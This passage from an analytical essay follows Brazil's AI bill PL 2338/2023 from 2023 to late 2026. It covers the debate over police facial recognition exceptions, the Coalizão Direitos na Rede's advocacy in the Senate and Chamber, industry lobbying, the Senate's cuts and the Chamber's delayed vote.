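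### Police facial recognition

These rights protect people least when police cameras scan everyone in a public place. Passers-by don't apply for anything, and they may learn of a mistake only when an officer stops them. An explanation afterwards does not undo the stop, so lawmakers have to decide whether to allow such scanning at all.

Article 15 of the May 2023 text allowed continuous remote biometric identification only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation linked to an individual criminal case. Police could then use it to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to find victims or missing people, and to deal with crimes in progress. The article therefore amounted to a moratorium until Congress passed such a law.

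In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, presented a draft that banned real-time identification in public spaces but made four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other way to obtain the proof
- searches for victims and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or physical safety
- crimes in progress that carry a maximum sentence of more than two years
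- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders

The 2024 draft no longer required a separate federal law, and it expressly required prior authorisation only for investigations. The 2023 text had required the responsible official to review a match before taking any action against the person identified. The 2024 draft weakened this safeguard by requiring a review without specifying when.

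On 9 May 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allies asked Gomes to delete all four exceptions. The allies included the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") and IBCCRIM, an institute of criminal law. They argued that the system would scan every passer-by, whatever reason the police had for switching on the cameras. People who expect surveillance may also stay away from protests. The Senate kept exceptions for policing in the text it approved that December.

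The allies' evidence from Brazil includes a mother and son whom police stopped violently in Bahia, and a football fan whom officers escorted from his place in a packed stadium in Sergipe. Sergipe stopped using its system after a mistaken arrest. These cases show that errors happen and can be serious, but not how often they happen or how much more often they happen to Black people. The submission gives no error rate for any Brazilian police force.

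Azevedo and colleagues rely on a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for evidence of racial disparity. It found that commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified gender from faces more accurately for white men than for Black people and women. Matching a face to a police list is a different task, so the study is a good reason to test the Brazilian systems by race, but it can't show their error rates. The question affects most of the country, since 47% of Brazilians described themselves as brown and 9.1% as Black in 2021.

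Azevedo and colleagues also cite a police trial in Wales in which innocent people's faces set off more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts. Even fairly accurate software can produce this result when very few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand. There will be about 100 false alerts and at most 10 correct ones, so about 91% of the alerts will be wrong. Better software reduces the number of innocent people stopped, but false alerts can still outnumber correct ones.

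The case for the exceptions is that some searches are urgent and that trained, supervised officers can catch the software's mistakes. It is strongest for a missing child, when the search has a clear purpose and an end. It is much weaker for arrest warrants, because police always have some to enforce and could use them to justify running the cameras permanently. Azevedo and colleagues reply that supervision does not remove the discriminatory effects, and that an officer alerted through a body camera may have only an instant to decide where to point a gun. A firm rule that someone must check the match first would help, but the 2024 draft had just removed the wording that required this.

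The demand for a complete ban comes from the Coalition and its allies. Guedes is not a named author of the 2023 technical note, and only organisations signed the 2024 submission. In their study, Guedes, Bioni and Garrote report that some people want to ban facial recognition in public security, but they do not endorse this demand.

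## Advocacy in the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies

On 2 July 2024, Guedes represented the Coalition at a hearing of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, where she called for a ban on police facial recognition. The Senate had created the committee in 2023 to combine the jurists' draft and several related bills into one text. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, a member of former president Jair Bolsonaro's party, had published a new version of PL 2338/2023 on 18 June, and the committee planned to vote on it two days after the hearing.

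### Guedes's testimony

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Guedes began by repeating her objection to PL 21/2020, that principles and private codes of conduct are not enough to prevent harm. The harms she listed included discrimination in access to essential services, the manipulation of children online and the loss of Indigenous languages.

She then disputed the claim that regulation would hold back innovation. Opponents of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code had made the same prediction in the early 1990s, she said, but Brazilians got safer products and the country did not fall behind. She also cited the European Commission's impact study for the EU AI Act, which estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. It put the extra costs for those systems at close to zero in sectors with similar existing duties and at 5% to 10% elsewhere.

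These figures are a fair reply to anyone who thinks the bill would burden the whole industry. But they are at best a rough guide to Brazil, where the share of high-risk systems depends on the country's own list and companies, and Guedes did not say what the 5% to 10% was a percentage of. She made a weaker argument when she said that people who still see regulation and innovation as opposed must want to keep violating rights. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais who spoke just before her, thought the new text was much better than the previous one, but he worried about the cost of human oversight and asked how a developer could guarantee software for ten years when it may change every day.

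The Coalition supported the June 2024 text, and Guedes urged the committee to approve it. She welcomed the return of a list of high-risk uses, the ban on autonomous weapons, and a supervisory system in which the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the sector regulators. She also defended the preliminary risk assessment, which critics at a hearing the day before had compared to prior censorship. She answered that it only determines which duties apply and does not by itself stop anyone from developing or using an AI system.

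She asked for two changes:

- The ban on live biometric identification in public spaces should have no exceptions for policing and criminal justice. Guedes repeated the Coalition's argument about discrimination and added that the technology wasted public money because it did not work well.
- Credit scoring should go back on the high-risk list, for the same reasons the Coalition later gave in its August 2025 paper.

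### The replies

Jean Paul Neumann spoke for Assespro, a federation of information technology companies with about 3,000 members. He wanted a law based on general principles, the model that Guedes had just rejected, and said that the civil code, the data protection law and other statutes already dealt with the risks. He predicted that governance could cost more than the AI project itself in some cases, which would favour large companies over start-ups, but he gave no example with figures. He argued more convincingly that a Brazilian company could have to answer for software it did not design, because he guessed that more than 90% of the models in use in Brazil come from third parties, mostly abroad.

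Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, argued for self-regulation. His sector can write a code in about four months, while some rules from regulatory agencies take more than two years to approve. That speed is an advantage in a field that changes so quickly, but it does little to help a customer who has a dispute with the companies that wrote the code.

The best evidence for Guedes's side came from Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, an anti-corruption organisation that belongs to the Coalition. In 2020, Transparência Brasil had surveyed AI tools used by public bodies, mostly at federal level. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development or use, and 47% had no measure of whether they worked. The survey was four years old and did not cover private companies, but it showed how little public bodies check their AI tools when no law requires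 it.

Viana answered Guedes's two requests at the end of the hearing. He acknowledged the concern about vulnerable groups, but said that the technology might improve and that the law could not stop a school or university from using cameras to recognise its own members. This barely addressed Guedes's request for a ban on police use in public places. Gomes added that he had narrowed the provision while accepting a technical request from the Ministry of Justice. Viana said credit was a matter for the sector and left it for later discussion. The text the Senate approved in December met neither request.

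### The campaign for a vote

The committee did not vote that July. In August, Ação Educativa, a Coalition member, warned in *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) that the delay threatened the bill's provisions on public participation, which the organisation already thought timid.

Through these months the Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede) argued for passing the bill and improving it. In an open letter in July, it called the bill a good guide for regulation with room for improvement and repeated its demand for a facial recognition ban, as Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reported. In October it published a leaflet for the public, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos* ("AI is already affecting everyone"). The leaflet's examples, chosen for different groups of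 readers, included schoolgirls in Rio de Janeiro and Recife whose classmates had made fake nude images of them. The leaflet also matched the bill's articles to the rights they would guarantee and called on Congress to advance the bill "já" (now).

The leaflet is less careful than the Coalition's submissions to Congress. For example, it says a system wrongly denied treatment to 90% of an insurer's elderly customers, but the news article it links to was about a lawsuit alleging that the system had a 90% error rate.

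### Lobbying and the Senate's cuts

The committee tried again to vote in November and failed. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, of the Coalition member Diracom, blamed technology companies, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and right-wing senators in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato. They wrote that the companies wanted fewer duties, the CNI also wanted to remove protections for workers, and the platforms and some of Bolsonaro's supporters opposed rules on the content that social networks recommend. They also wrote that the federal government, which had quietly supported the bill, pushed for a weaker text once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks.

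Gomes presented the resulting version on 28 November. It let more kinds of project qualify for simplified duties, including those "of public interest", a potentially broad category. It dropped most of the article on workers, including human review of automated decisions that affect employees and measures against mass dismissals. The opponents did not get everything they wanted, as the regulator kept its power to add new high-risk uses. Valente and Martins had feared a closed list.

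Recommendation systems were still on that list. At the July hearing, Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders had quoted the clause, which covered large-scale automated content recommendation designed to maximise the time people spend on a platform. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil backed the new text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), despite the losses for workers, and warned that industry wanted this clause deleted. It also accused industry of trying to remove the copyright chapter and exempt more stages of development from impact assessment. The same day, Guedes represented the Coalition at a Senate human rights committee hearing on AI. A week later, the Senate approved a text without the clause on recommendation systems. In its case study *Brazilian Civil Society’s Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, CIVICUS, a global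 alliance of civil society groups, attributes the omission to pressure from technology companies.

The temporary committee approved the bill on 5 December after a deal between the government and the opposition. The deal removed two passages on "information integrity", which the bill defined as the result of an environment that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information available. One passage listed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism as a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. The other, article 31, required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system.

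The opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, said he was concerned that these passages would harm freedom of expression, according to an Agência Brasil report carried by Brasil de Fato. Other opponents, along with large technology companies, called such references censorship, CIVICUS writes. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that can impose heavier duties on a platform over risks to "reliable" information must judge what is reliable, and a cautious platform might remove lawful posts to avoid trouble.

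But senators removed more than their objection required. Both passages named freedom of expression among the things to protect, and article 31 also covered fundamental rights in general and the environment. Senators could have deleted the two words they objected to and kept the developer's duty.

The government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, said the deal had not harmed the principle of information integrity, because the bill still included it as one of the foundations of AI use in Brazil. André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to the Coalition, called the deal a further dilution of the text but thought it might have no effect, for the same reason. That is optimistic by the standard Guedes applied to PL 21/2020, since a foundation without a duty attached to it leaves companies to decide what it requires.

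### The vote and the case for a weaker text

The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Artists including the singer Marina Sena and the actor Paulo Betti attended. Guedes told Brasil de Fato that approval was urgent because people in Brazil were already developing and using AI. She said the text ensured a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should consider further amendments and other issues.

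She also said the law had to consider copyright because many digital artists were losing work to AI, which "uses human work". The Coalition's emphasis had changed since 2022, when it wanted a wider copyright exception for training AI systems. Its October 2024 leaflet listed artists' consent and payment among the bill's benefits. Payment for training data would help artists whose work a developer uses, but it would not stop an illustrator from losing clients to an image generator. The provisions closest to that problem were the worker protections that Gomes had removed in November.

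Guedes had reasons to support the bill despite the Senate's cuts. It still had bans, an open list of high-risk uses, impact assessments and a chapter of rights, none of which Brazil would have if the bill failed. Rejecting it could have helped PL 21/2020, a weaker bill that was still pending before the same committee in July 2024. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, told CIVICUS that some people continued to push for that bill's approach. The Chamber could also still restore what the Senate had cut.

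Valente and Martins criticized the bill's exceptions, arguing that advanced rules have little effect if they apply to only a few systems. They did not ask senators to reject the bill, so they disagreed with Guedes mostly about how valuable it was.

Compromise also weakens bargaining power, because each concession becomes the starting point for the next round. In July 2024 Guedes was defending a mandatory preliminary assessment by companies, and the bill then treated recommendation systems as high-risk. By August 2025 the Coalition was asking the Chamber to restore both provisions. Supporting the Senate's text was probably still the right choice, given the alternatives, but it depended on the Chamber being at least as receptive as the Senate.

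### In the Chamber

That was doubtful from the start. In *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, Martins (2025) wrote in February 2025 that circumstances had changed within two months of the Senate vote. Donald Trump had taken office in the United States and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In Brazil, industry groups and data centre executives had joined the technology companies in arguing that regulation would hinder innovation.

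The Chamber set up a special committee on AI, and the Coalition ran a training course on the subject for deputies and their staff. On 7 August 2025 the Coalition sent the committee its briefing papers on rights and risk classification and asked for meetings in Brasília between 18 and 21 August (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2025). The letter listed Guedes and Fernanda Rodrigues, of the research institute IRIS, as contacts for the AI working group. In its paper on rights, *Rol de Direitos* (2025), the Coalition called the existence of the bill's rights section non-negotiable. This was a clearer limit than Guedes's "minimum", although it left room to bargain over the section's contents.

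The committee heard more from companies than from groups like the Coalition. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted the speakers at its hearings from the second one onwards:

| Sector | Share of speakers |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
| Technical and scientific community | 15% |

Companies had about three speakers for every two from civil society. Data Privacy Brasil warns that some speakers had more than one affiliation, which could change the percentages. A count of speakers also doesn't measure their influence on the deputies. The gap is probably wider outside the hearings. Curzi pointed out that most Brazilian civil society groups work far from Brasília and struggle to pay for lawyers and constant advocacy, while companies can afford to meet lawmakers in private all the time. In December 2025, a year after the Senate vote, the Coalition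 publicly called for more transparency and civil society participation in the Chamber's work on the bill.

In 2026, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) asked the Chamber to leave adequate time between publishing the rapporteur's text and the final vote, so that different sectors could respond. Critics had complained that the Chamber rushed when it passed PL 21/2020 in 2021, and the public could again have had very little time to read the rapporteur's text.

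The Chamber delayed its vote on the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Motta had reason to want those talks because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had no general AI law to follow but did have to meet the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign.

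In PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, presented the bill during the campaign as part of an economic opportunity that Brazil must not miss. His critics expect him to weaken it. On 27 November 2026, Lourenço (2026) reported in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that Ribeiro had argued for more flexible AI rules, visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip, and been rapporteur for a bill giving tax breaks to data centres. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused him of trying to strip AI regulation of its substance. The article was mainly about a separate bill on competition in digital markets, and the deputy's support for data centres does not prove what he will do with PL 2338/2023. At the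 end of November, the AI bill was apparently still waiting for a vote in the Chamber, almost two years after it left the Senate.
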